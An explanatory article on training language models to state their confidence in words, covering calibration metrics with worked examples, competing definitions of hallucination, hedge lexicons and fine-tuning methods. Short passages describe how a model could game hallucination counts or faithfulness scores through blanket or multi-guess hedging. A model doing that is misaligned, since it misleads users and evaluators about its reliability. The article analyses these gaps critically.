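# Training language models to express uncertainty in words, and what it does to factual accuracy

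## What it means for a model to say how sure it is

A language model is a program that learns from a large collection of text and answers questions by generating more text. Its false statements tend to read just like its true ones. In March 2025 the Columbia Journalism Review asked several chatbots to identify news articles from short extracts. ChatGPT answered wrongly 67% of the time, used phrases such as "it's possible" in only 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer, according to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025). Since about 2022 researchers have been training models to attach a statement of confidence to their answers, so that people can tell which ones need checking. This is usually called verbalized uncertainty.

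### One question, four answers

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source language model, for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday, and told it to respond only if it knew. Three attempts gave three dates, all wrong: 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. (The right date is in autumn.)

A model could state one of these dates flatly ("15 June"). It could add a hedge, a word or phrase that lowers the speaker's commitment to a claim ("Possibly 15 June, but I'm not certain"). It could add a percentage ("15 June; I am 10% confident"), or it could abstain ("I don't know"). All of these answers except the abstention contain the same false date. The hedge and the percentage change the stated confidence, which is the degree of certainty that the text expresses. Percentages are easier to score than words. In studies that Ulmer and colleagues review,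 people used and understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%.

To produce "15 June; I am 10% confident", a model has to settle on a date and judge how likely that date is to be right. The judgement can change even when the answer doesn't. In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026), models judged the same set of answers in six languages, and their confidence varied with the language of the judging although the accuracy of the answers was unchanged. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) also distinguishes confidence in a particular answer from a judgement of whether the model can answer the question at all.

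A model's internal activity can contain a good estimate of whether its answer is right, but the confidence it states often doesn't reflect that estimate. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) compares stated confidence with a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. In both model families tested, the probe separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did, and stated confidence was systematically too high.

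### Where training comes in

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text by adjusting its internal numerical settings, called weights. Most of its factual knowledge comes from this stage, as do many of the gaps. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues prove that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

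Supervised fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of prompts, each paired with a response for the model to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a scoring rule or a second model gives each one a number (the reward), and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. Researchers call both methods post-training.

Either method can change the answers, the confidence, or both. Fine-tuning examples that contain Kalai's real birthday might correct the date, while examples that pair 15 June with "I'm not certain" change only the wording around the false date. A reward for right answers alone encourages the model to guess, since an abstention gets no reward. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, point to growing evidence that pretrained models hold fairly good information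 about their own uncertainty and that post-training degrades it. Training the confidence could also make the answers worse, so *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) reports accuracy separately to check for this.

### Ten answers from two models

Suppose that two models answer the same ten questions and each gets six right. Model A attaches 60% confidence to every answer. Model B attaches 80% to five answers, of which four are right, and 40% to the other five, of which two are right. (Ten answers are far too few to establish anything about a real model, so imagine the same proportions over thousands.)

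| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.71 |

Accuracy here is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, with an abstention counting as not correct. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right at that level of confidence. Both models have it perfectly: of Model A's 60% answers, 60% are right, and Model B's two groups come out at 80% and 40%, as stated. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the size of the bins:

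ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

- Model A: 10/10 × |0.6 − 0.6| = 0
- Model B: 5/10 × |0.8 − 0.8| + 5/10 × |0.4 − 0.4| = 0

The result depends somewhat on how the researcher draws the bins. Ten or fifteen bins of equal width are common, and some papers repeat the calculation with bins that hold equal numbers of answers.

The Brier score is the squared difference between each answer's stated confidence and its outcome, averaged over all answers. The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lower score is better.

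- Model A: [6 × (0.6 − 1)² + 4 × (0.6 − 0)²] ÷ 10 = (0.96 + 1.44) ÷ 10 = 0.24
- Model B, 80% group: 4 × (0.8 − 1)² + 1 × (0.8 − 0)² = 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.80
- Model B, 40% group: 2 × (0.4 − 1)² + 3 × (0.4 − 0)² = 0.72 + 0.48 = 1.20
- Model B: (0.80 + 1.20) ÷ 10 = 0.20

It is also a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster whose answer has a 40% chance of being right gets the best expected score by stating 40%.

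Unlike Model A, Model B has discrimination, meaning that its stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one right and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with a tie counting as half a win. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 possible pairs.

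- Model A: all 24 pairs tie, so AUROC = 12 ÷ 24 = 0.50, no better than a coin flip.
- Model B: the right answer has the higher confidence in 4 × 3 = 12 pairs and the lower in 2 × 1 = 2. The remaining 10 pairs tie. AUROC = (12 + 5) ÷ 24 ≈ 0.71.

Someone with time to check only five of the ten answers can't use Model A's figures to choose which ones. Five picked at random will contain, on average, two of the four errors. With Model B, it makes sense to check the five answers given 40% confidence, which include three of the four errors. The other two answers in that group are correct, and the fourth error is missed because it is among the answers given 80% confidence.

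The Brier score reflects this difference because it measures both calibration and discrimination. Statisticians split it into reliability − resolution + uncertainty. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy and is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for both models. Reliability measures miscalibration and is 0 for both. Resolution measures how far accuracy in each group departs from overall accuracy. It is 0 for Model A, which has only one group, and 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6)² + 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.6)² = 0.04 for Model B. This accounts for the whole gap between their Brier scores of 0.24 and 0.20.

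Something close to this pair turns up in real data. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares stated confidence with a signal drawn from consensus in the model's behaviour. Their calibration errors were 0.036 and 0.043, too close to tell apart, but the consensus signal had more than twice the resolution. (The pooled figures cover somewhat different sets of questions for each signal, so the comparison is not a clean one.)

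AUROC has a limitation too, since it depends only on the order of the figures. If Model B stated 99% in place of 80% and 98% in place of 40%, its AUROC would still be 0.71, but its ECE would rise from 0 to 0.385. The ranking of the answers would be unchanged, but someone who took the numbers at face value would not check any of the answers. Some researchers choose AUROC because it ignores scale. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) prefers it because stated confidence is often on the wrong scale but may still put answers in a useful order.

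Even a model with a respectable AUROC gives many right answers the same level of confidence as wrong ones. Yona and colleagues simulated a model with almost perfect calibration, an AUROC of 0.71 and 25% of its answers wrong. To reduce wrong answers to 5% of all questions by withholding answers below a confidence threshold, they had to withhold 52% of the right answers too. At an AUROC of 0.85, the top of the range they find in the literature for realistic factual questions, they still had to withhold about 28% of the right answers.

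Without special training or prompting, the words do much worse than that. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions, each once in full and once with its main referent missing, without asking them to state their confidence. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so a user who checked only the hedged answers would have missed three quarters of the errors. The AUROC is 0.56, mostly because in a typical pair of one right and one wrong answer, neither is hedged.

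### Two meanings of "hallucination"

Researchers define "hallucination" differently, so two models that make the same number of false claims can hallucinate equally often under one definition but not under another. Some researchers count any incorrect output. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey, applies the word to every response outside the set of correct ones. Others count only errors stated confidently. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), another survey, describes hallucinations as incorrect statements "with a highly confident tone". Yona and colleagues argue for this narrower definition and conclude that a suitably hedged error is not a hallucination but a hypothesis for the user to consider.

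Suppose a model gives the ten answers without hedging, and four are wrong. After training, it gives the same answers but puts "possibly" in front of the five that Model B rated at 40%. The hallucination rate is still 40% by the broad definition, but it falls from 40% to 10% by the narrow one because three of the four errors are now hedged. Both rates are correct, but neither reflects that two right answers are now hedged as well.

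Researchers do not use the word "hallucination" consistently. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 of the first authors, of whom 23 thought that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty and four reported having done so in their own work. Sometimes the meaning shifts within a single paper. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, open with "confident, plausible falsehoods" and later label a chart of all incorrect responses "hallucination rate".

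The grading rules add to the problem because they treat some kinds of hedging differently from others. SimpleQA, a widely used set of short factual questions from *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), uses a language model to mark each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A correct reply may include hedging, and a false reply counts as incorrect even if it hedges, so "possibly 15 June" is an error if the date is wrong. But under the revised rules of *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a reply that lists several guesses counts as not attempted. A model could therefore lower its error count by learning to offer three dates instead of one, without learning any new facts.

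Papers even calculate the hallucination rate differently. Suppose a model gives six right answers and two wrong ones, and abstains twice. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) divides the wrong answers by all questions, which gives 20%. *MedMemoryBench* (2026) divides them by the wrong answers and abstentions combined, which gives 50%. Two models that know about equally much can also have different rates if one abstains more. On the benchmark in *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both gave acceptable descriptions for 38.80% of the entities, but their hallucination rates were 30.00% and 58.67%, because the Llama model declined far more often and so made fewer false claims.

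A *fabrication* is a specific false claim that a model makes, however sure it says it is. A *confident error* is a false claim made without a hedge or with high stated confidence. If a model is asked for a date and 15 June is wrong, the answer "15 June" is both, "Possibly 15 June" is only a fabrication, and "I don't know" is neither.

A developer's announcement that a model has learned to express uncertainty leaves three questions open. Does the model make fewer false claims, or the same ones in different words? Do its hedges and percentages now show which answers are likely to be wrong? And do people rely on the model differently, checking the doubtful answers and accepting the sound ones? Better hedges and percentages do not guarantee that people will use the model differently, especially if they simply prefer decisive answers, an objection that Yona and colleagues discuss.

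## Choosing what the words should match

Before training a model to say "70% sure", a developer has to decide what the figure should match. It could match how often answers given at 70% are correct, or how consistently the model gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. The developer could also judge the figure by whether people who read the answer form accurate expectations about the truth.

### Correctness, consistency and readers

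Stated confidence is usually meant to match correctness, so that 70% of the answers given at 70% confidence are right. Most existing calibration methods work this way, according to *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025). Anyone with an answer key can check the match, and a person deciding whether to look up a date would want to know how likely the answer is to be right.

But calibration to correctness describes groups of answers and guarantees little about any one of them. Model A from the earlier example, which gave every answer 60%, is perfectly calibrated. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, argue that a weak model learned to predict text but is scored on a different task, telling true claims from false ones. If it can't do that task, it can only be calibrated by hedging every answer equally.

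They propose matching the wording to the model's intrinsic uncertainty, meaning how much its answers disagree when someone asks the same question repeatedly. Suppose a model describes Barack Obama as an American politician and then gives 1961 as his year of birth, hedged with "I think" and "I'm not sure". The response contains two claims, and each claim gets two scores between 0 and 1. Decisiveness is the probability that a reader would give the claim, going only by the wording. Intrinsic confidence comes from asking the question again several times:

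intrinsic confidence = 1 − (new answers that contradict the claim ÷ all new answers)

faithfulness = 1 − average over all claims of |decisiveness − intrinsic confidence|

If the first claim scores 1 for both decisiveness and intrinsic confidence, and the birth year scores 0.5 for decisiveness and 0.9 for intrinsic confidence, faithfulness is 1 − (0 + 0.4) ÷ 2 = 0.8. The model loses 0.2 for hedging more than its confidence warrants. It would lose the same amount if it stated the birth year flatly with an intrinsic confidence of 0.6.

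In the 2024 study, a second language model, Google's Gemini Ultra, extracted the claims, scored the wording and looked for contradictions among 20 repeated answers. The study tested for contradiction because models' answers often differ in detail without conflicting, as with "Hawaii" and "Honolulu, Hawaii." On 100 examples, Gemini Ultra's confidence scores had a correlation of 0.97 with scores based on the researchers' own labels.

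Averaging faithfulness over all answers would favor models that answer consistently. A model that never hedges gets an average equal to its average intrinsic confidence, so the more consistent of two such models would look more faithful. The researchers therefore sort answers into ten bins by intrinsic confidence and give each bin equal weight in a measure they call conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG). On this measure, a model that never hedges scores 0.5. The five Gemini and GPT models in the study scored between 0.52 and 0.57 when asked plainly, and the best score with an instruction to hedge was 0.70.

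A model can get a high cMFG score with wording that is unrelated to its confidence. If it worded every answer with a decisiveness of 0.5, the gap between decisiveness and confidence would average only 0.25 across the bins. It would score 0.75, more than any model in the 2024 study. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) nevertheless treats 0.5 as the score for any wording unrelated to confidence, as does *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), which introduced a fine-tuning method called Faithful Uncertainty Tuning. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) revises the measure to cover only the range of confidence that a model uses, but a constant hedge in the middle of a narrower range would score even higher. A good cMFG score therefore needs a separate check that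 the hedges vary with the model's confidence.

In 2024, Band and colleagues proposed a target based on what readers come to believe. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) describes their proposal as treating a confidence statement as calibrated if it allows users to make calibrated predictions. Readers who come away 70% sure of something should be right 70% of the time. This target suits long texts, where a reader may form one belief from several sentences.

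It also catches a mistake that the other two targets can miss. Suppose a model says "likely" for answers that are right 60% of the time, and its readers take the word to mean 70%. The model may have had exactly the right figure, but its readers' forecasts are still ten points too high. The drawback is that the result depends on who the readers are, and testing it takes either people or a model that stands in for them. (Decisiveness has the same problem, since it too is a reader's estimate.)

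### When a model is consistently wrong

Suppose a model answers a question about a birthday with "15 June", and the date is wrong. Asked 20 more times, it gives the same date 19 times and another date once, so its intrinsic confidence is 1 − 1/20 = 0.95. "Almost certainly 15 June" is a faithful answer, with a score close to 1. If "Possibly 15 June, but I'm not certain" has a decisiveness of 0.4, it scores only 0.45.

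If the wording should match correctness, it depends on how often the model's similar answers are right. If the model is right about 60% of the time when it gives an obscure birthday this consistently, the calibrated figure is 60%. Stating 95% on such questions gives an expected Brier score of 0.6 × 0.05² + 0.4 × 0.95² ≈ 0.36, which is worse than the 0.24 for stating 60%. Training for correctness would therefore push the model towards 60%, while training for faithfulness would push it towards 95%. The reader can't tell from either figure that this date is wrong, but 60% gives them a reason to check.

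The targets can also conflict in the other direction. A model might be uncertain between two dates even though its first answer to such questions is right nine times out of ten. Its answer would then need to sound doubtful to be faithful but confident to be calibrated.

Yona, Aharoni and Geva defend the faithful wording with a thought experiment about a model that has absorbed falsehoods from conspiracy channels and may repeat a false claim very consistently. Training it to add "I'm really not sure" would make it misreport its own state, which they regard as a failure of truthfulness. That is a fair point if the hedge is supposed to describe the model's state. But most people who ask a factual question want to know about the world, and they would be better off if the model hedged its false claim.

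Both targets call for the same wording if the answers a model repeats 60% of the time are right 60% of the time, and the same holds at every other rate. In practice, the targets seem to differ. Liu and colleagues tested 19 models on 10 datasets and found that leading methods for calibrating confidence to correctness mostly failed to make the wording more faithful, and could make it less so.

### Counting only confident errors as hallucinations

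Yona and colleagues (2026) use the narrower definition of hallucination, which counts only confident errors, in a larger proposal about faithful uncertainty. They argue that models have become more accurate on factual questions mostly by storing more facts, and much less by getting better at recognizing which facts they know. They conjecture that this second skill may always be limited. If every error counts as a hallucination, a model that can't reliably tell what it knows must guess or abstain.

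Suppose a model has 60% confidence in each of 100 answers, and 60 of them are right. The only way to avoid the 40 errors is to withhold all 100 answers, which also loses the 60 correct ones. Under the proposal, the model gives all 100 and marks each as uncertain, so the reader can treat them as hypotheses to check. Yona and colleagues compare this to a doctor whom patients trust because she distinguishes the diagnoses she is sure of from those she is still testing.

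They argue that faithful wording is feasible because it only has to reflect how the model tends to answer, which depends entirely on the model's weights. The model doesn't need to know what is true. A developer can measure how it tends to answer by sampling, even when nobody knows the correct answer. A hedge in a single answer can also be tested, because "I'm confident" means that the model would probably say the same thing again, and "I'm uncertain" means that it might well contradict itself.

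The argument is persuasive about what developers can train, but less complete about what readers gain. The example arrives at 60 correct answers by assuming that the model's intrinsic confidence is calibrated. If answers the model repeated 60% of the time were right only 20% of the time, a faithful "60% sure" would mislead readers. The assumption is reasonable, because there is evidence that language models contain well-calibrated confidence signals, but a developer would still have to check it for each model and type of question.

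The narrower count also creates a loophole, because a model that put "possibly" in front of everything would have no hallucinations. Yona and colleagues rule this out by requiring the hedges to be faithful, but a constant hedge can score 0.75 on cMFG, their summary measure.

#### Four objections

One objection is that models may already contain a usable signal of truth that researchers haven't learned to extract. The probe results described earlier give this some support, since a model's internal activity separated right from wrong answers better than its stated confidence did. Yona and colleagues think the search for such a signal is worthwhile but doubt that a single signal covers the vast number of obscure facts. They point out that truth probes often fail on new kinds of data and that models make some errors with high internal confidence. They also cite Joglekar and colleagues (2025),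 who trained models to confess to intentional violations and found that the ability did not transfer to hallucinations. This evidence counts against a universal signal, but a signal that worked only for, say, dates and places would still be useful, and would be a reason to train for correctness on those questions.

Consistent errors are a more serious problem for the proposal. The model that answers "15 June" 19 times out of 20 will still say it confidently after faithful training, so the reader gets no warning. Yona and colleagues accept such errors as "honest mistakes", still count them as hallucinations, and leave fixing them to methods that give models more knowledge. Counting them keeps them visible in the statistics but doesn't help the reader. Training for correctness could flag some of them, at least where they cluster in recognisable kinds of question.

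Another objection is commercial. Users may prefer decisive answers and see frequent hedging as incompetence, which may partly explain why models trained on human ratings sound so sure. Yona and colleagues reply that their proposal applies to factual questions, not creative writing, and that in a long answer the model can flag a single date or line of code without interrupting the rest. This answers the objection for creative writing and long answers, but users who ask only for a date may still dislike a hedged reply.

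Finally, work on expressing uncertainty might take effort away from making models more accurate. Yona and colleagues answer that the two complement each other and that companies already have strong incentives to build knowledgeable models. That is probably true, but the narrower definition also makes it easier for companies to lower a published hallucination rate, since they only have to change how their models word answers. They could avoid this by publishing the number of fabrications next to the number of confident errors.

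### Numbers or words

Whatever the target, the developer must choose between percentages, such as "70%", and words, such as "probably". Percentages are more precise, but Cerda-Mardini and colleagues note that people with weak numeracy often misread them. Many doctors struggle with risk figures too. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, add that people don't normally ask for a confidence score, while a hedge fits naturally into a sentence. Words can also explain the doubt. "It depends on what you meant" and "I don't recall" call for different responses from the user, but "70%" could mean either.

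To score words, researchers have to turn them into probabilities. The simplest way is to ask people what each phrase means to them. *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022) lists median answers from a survey by Wade Fagen-Ulmschneider, including these:

| Phrase | Median reading | Spread (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Highly likely | 90% | ±8.4 |
| Likely | 70% | ±11.3 |
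| Probably | 70% | ±12.9 |
| About even | 50% | ±4.9 |
| Unlikely | 20% | ±15.0 |
| Improbable | 10% | ±17.5 |
| Almost no chance | 2% | ±17.0 |

People agree most about what "about even" means and least about phrases for small probabilities. Nobody can give a probability below zero, so a spread of 17 points around 2% must come from some much higher readings, perhaps by people who misread the phrase. One reader can easily take "likely" to mean 60% and another 80%. If a model uses "likely" for answers that are right 70% of the time, it will be ten points off for both readers.

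### How models read and choose the phrases

Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to assign a probability to each of 11 phrases ten times, and compared the results with human averages that Mosteller and Youtz had pooled from 20 studies. The models ranked the phrases in the same order as people and gave nearly the same probabilities for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They gave higher probabilities than people did for most of the other phrases.

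The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% and people at about 37%. The human average is misleading because some people read "possible" as close to zero and others as close to 50%. The models' figures for "likely" and "unlikely" were also closer to those of exact opposites, which would add up to 100%. They add up to about 96%, compared with 85% for people.

Petridis and colleagues also checked whether each model matched numbers and phrases consistently. They gave it a number, asked for a matching phrase, and then asked in a separate query what number that phrase meant. Most models gave a number close to the original, but for a few, the results were statistically no better than chance.

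All these tests used phrases on their own, but the rest of the sentence can affect how a phrase is interpreted. Petridis and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Belem and colleagues, in which models gave the same phrase a higher probability when they took the accompanying statement to be true. The effect was much larger than in people. This could distort the measure of faithfulness, which relies on a judge model to score the wording alone. "Probably 15 June" might get a higher decisiveness score if the judge's own answer is also 15 June. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* reports a correlation of 0.884 between a judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and human ratings of short answers. That is reassuring about the scores in general, but it doesn't rule out this bias.

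Cerda-Mardini and colleagues studied the opposite task, in which a model starts from a probability and chooses a phrase. They gave nine models sets of simulated risk estimates, presented as the chance of an event such as a flood or cancer. The models picked one of seven phrases for how likely the event was and one of seven for how certain the estimate was. GPT-5.4's likelihood phrases were within 8 percentage points of expert definitions on average. Seven of the other models, most of them small, were off by 24 to 41 points.

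None of the nine models was good at the second choice. They mostly used middling phrases such as "somewhat certain", whether the estimates were tightly grouped or widely scattered. Some of this may be sensible caution, and the better models did improve when the researchers measured scatter by variance. Giving the models the summary statistics directly made no difference, so they seem to have trouble choosing the words. A model that estimates its own confidence well internally could have the same trouble, and might need training in vocabulary as well.

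### Datasets and lexicons of hedges

Surveys of a few fixed phrases leave out much of what models write, such as "if memory serves" or "my best guess is". Tao and colleagues had four models write answers to 200 questions at five levels of confidence and sampled 10,000 of those answers. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, rated how confident each answer sounded from 0 to 100, with five ratings per answer.

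The researchers then discarded about three quarters of the 50,000 ratings. They first identified workers who had followed the instructions, then kept only ratings within one standard deviation of those workers' average for each level. The dataset kept the 1,622 answers that still had at least three ratings. This filtering removed careless ratings, but it must also have removed some honest disagreement, so the final averages make readers appear to agree more than they do. Tao and colleagues say that "I believe the answer is apple" could reasonably mean 30% or 70%.

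They used the discarded answers to train a small model that turns a sentence into a confidence score. Its typical error on the final dataset was about 7 points. GPT-5 was off by about 17 points with the prompt from the 2024 study of faithful uncertainty, and by about 14 with a simpler one. Part of the small model's advantage may come from learning the habits of this group of workers, but a version trained without human ratings was still typically off by only about 9 points. Both versions are far cheaper to run than GPT-5.

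Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, built a lexicon of 115 phrases by converting the results of several older psychological studies to a common scale. Each phrase's value is based on an average of 336 ratings. "Toss-up" has a value of 0.50 and "definite" has a value of 0.99. If an answer contains several hedges, they average the values, because people tend to do the same.

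They then prompted GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 to hedge and scored the answers with this human lexicon. In seven of eight model-dataset pairs, the scores separated right answers from wrong ones clearly better than chance. The exception was GPT-4o on a set of school mathematics problems, where the scores did worse than chance. Duan and colleagues attribute the mixed results to a difference between what the phrases mean to people and how models use them.

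Their solution, called VOCAL, learns a separate value for each phrase from a model's own record. It also pulls the values of phrases with similar meanings towards each other, which helps with rare phrases. If every answer contained only one hedge, the best value for "very likely" would essentially be the share of "very likely" answers that turned out right. If that share is 55%, software can treat the phrase as 55% and withhold the answer. But a person will still take "very likely" to mean something much higher, because the text hasn't changed.

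*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) does change the text. Its system estimates how confident an answer sounds, corrects the estimate using a record of right and wrong answers, and looks up hedges that fit the corrected figure. A language model then rewrites the answer with those hedges. The lexicon stores a distribution of readings for each phrase, so the system can distinguish a phrase that everyone reads as 60% from one that averages 60% but that readers interpret differently. However, the readings come from language models, which read "possible" very differently from people, so the models may not disagree about a phrase in the same way human readers do.

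Yeh and colleagues also use "faithfulness" differently. Their score measures how surprised readers would be to learn whether the answer was right, with a larger penalty if the readers all interpreted the wording the same way. The model that confidently repeats the wrong birthday would score badly, although it is almost perfectly faithful by the 2024 definition.

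## Building training examples and fine-tuning on them

A model can't learn its own confidence by imitating people, because it finds different questions hard. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, note that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, outperformed most people on a computer security quiz but was much worse at sums such as 2 × 3 × 7. The developer therefore has to build training examples from the model's own answers, usually in five steps:

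1. Collect the model's answers to a set of questions.
2. Estimate a confidence for each answer.
3. Turn the estimate into a percentage or a phrase and add it to the answer.
4. Fine-tune the model on the resulting examples.
5. Test it on kinds of question that the training set did not contain.

### One training example from 20 samples

Faithful Uncertainty Tuning (FUT), the method from *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, estimates confidence from agreement among repeated answers. It then looks up a hedge in this table, which draws on a 2022 review of how people match phrases to probabilities:

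| Share of the other samples that don't contradict the answer | Hedge |
|---|---|
| 0–10% | Impossible |
| 10–20% | Almost impossible |
| 20–30% | Unlikely |
| 30–40% | Somewhat doubtful |
| 40–55% | Possible |
| 55–70% | Likely |
| 70–80% | Quite likely |
| 80–90% | Very likely |
| 90–100% | Certain |

Suppose a developer asks a model for Adam Kalai's birthday 20 times. It answers 15 June 12 times, 3 July five times and 1 January three times. To label one of the 15 June answers, the developer compares it with the other 19. Eleven give the same date and eight contradict it:

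confidence = 1 − 8/19 ≈ 0.58

The table maps a confidence of 0.58 to "likely". A second language model then rewrites "His birthday is 15 June" as "It is likely that his birthday is 15 June". The question and the rewritten sentence form one training example. When calculating confidence, the developer doesn't compare an answer with itself, because the two would always agree. Otherwise, a date that came up only once would get a confidence of 1/20 instead of 0.

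The other samples become training examples too. Each 3 July answer agrees with four of the other 19 (0.21, "unlikely"), and each 1 January answer agrees with two (0.11, "almost impossible"). Training on all 20 teaches the model to keep giving each date about as often as before and to change only the wording. All three dates are wrong, but the procedure doesn't check them against the truth.

### Four ways to estimate confidence

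Agreement among samples is one of four common sources of labels:

| Source of the label | What the developer needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on a group of similar questions | An answer key and a way to group the questions | Easy and hard questions in a group get the same label |
| Agreement among repeated samples | Many answers to each question | A consistent error gets a high label |
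| The model's own rating | One more query per answer | The ratings are poor on some kinds of question |
| A trained predictor of correctness | An answer key and a second model to train | The predictor may mostly learn which questions are hard |

Group accuracy and trained predictors suit developers who want the words to match correctness, while agreement suits those who want them to match intrinsic uncertainty. Developers can collect a model's own rating without an answer key, but to make it match correctness they usually have to adjust it using some questions whose answers they know.

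*ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) objects to three of these sources because group accuracy assumes that the questions in a group are equivalent, sampling takes extra computation and adds random noise, and a model's judgement adds its own bias. Sampling noise can be considerable. If a model gives an answer 60% of the time, an estimate of that rate from 19 comparisons will typically be off by about 11 percentage points, which is enough to change "likely" to "possible" or "quite likely". With the ten samples per question used to train FUT models, the typical error is about 16 points. The individual labels are therefore rough, though some of the error averages out over thousands of training examples.

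### A trained predictor: BlenderBot

In an early attempt, *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration* (2020, later revised), Mielke, Szlam and colleagues used a predictor of correctness. They gave trivia questions to BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot built for small talk, and it answered only 4.8% of them correctly. It answered about 29% of the questions confidently, but only 14% of those answers were correct.

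The predictor was a small network that took BlenderBot's internal activity for the question and the answer as input. The researchers trained it on 50,000 questions, marking each of the chatbot's replies right or wrong by searching its text for the correct answer. The predictor's expected calibration error was 0.018, but this is weak evidence of skill because a predictor that gave every answer a 5% chance would also have an error close to zero. A version that used only the question did almost as well, so much of what the predictor learned may have been which questions BlenderBot tended to get wrong.

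To act on the predictions, the researchers taught BlenderBot to respond to control tokens, which are markers in the input that select a style. The three styles were admitting ignorance, expressing doubt and answering confidently. They fine-tuned the chatbot on 25,000 trivia questions, each with the token that matched the tone of its original reply. After this stage, changing the token often changed the answer as well. With the confident token, only 57% of the originally correct answers stayed correct.

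A second stage of fine-tuning gave BlenderBot its original reply along with the question, and added a marker for keeping the content the same. This raised the share of correct answers that BlenderBot kept when rewriting to 88%. In the finished system, BlenderBot drafts a reply and the predictor scores it. BlenderBot then rewrites the reply with the confident marker if the score is above 0.375, and with the doubtful marker otherwise.

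After this recalibration, 38.9% of the confident answers were right, up from 13.7% on the same questions. The system achieved this mostly by being confident much less often. Of 3,793 test answers, the number of confident ones fell from 1,062 to 72. That works out at a fall from about 917 confident errors to 44, but also from about 145 confident right answers to 28. Overall accuracy was 5.1%, not significantly different from before. When asked what kind of animal a garron is, for instance, the original chatbot answered that it was a lizard. The recalibrated one wasn't sure, but thought it was a lizard, and added that Garron was also a town in France. (A garron is a small, sturdy horse.)

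### Group accuracy: GPT-3 and arithmetic

Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to state its own confidence, without a separate predictor. They wrote 21 arithmetic tasks and divided each into sub-tasks by the number of digits and the way the numbers were written. They trained it on the seven tasks built around addition, subtraction and rounding, using 100 questions from each sub-task, about 10,000 examples in all. If GPT-3 got 44 of the 100 questions in a sub-task right, they labeled every answer in that sub-task "44%".

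They held the answers fixed throughout. The fine-tuned model stated its confidence in answers that GPT-3 had given before the training, so any improvement in the scores had to come from the confidence. These are the Brier scores on two kinds of question outside the training set (lower is better):

| Source of the confidence | Several possible answers | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage stated after fine-tuning | 0.220 | 0.155 |
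| Probability of the answer's text, without fine-tuning | 0.374 | 0.104 |
| Probability of the word "True", after fine-tuning | 0.337 | 0.117 |
| Same percentage for every answer | 0.341 | 0.153 |

The last row uses the constant percentage that scored best on the training questions. It does badly on questions with several possible answers, such as "Name any prime number below 208", because GPT-3's median accuracy was 65% on these and only 21% on the training questions. The fine-tuned model needed to express more confidence on these questions, which were unlike any it had trained on. It did, but not by enough.

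On multiplication and division, the stated percentages were no better than the constant guess. GPT-3 was about as accurate on these questions as on the training set, so the constant was already close to its actual accuracy. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 19.0 points for the fine-tuned model and 8.5 for the constant. The other two methods did clearly better than both, so GPT-3 had useful information about these answers that its stated percentages didn't reflect.

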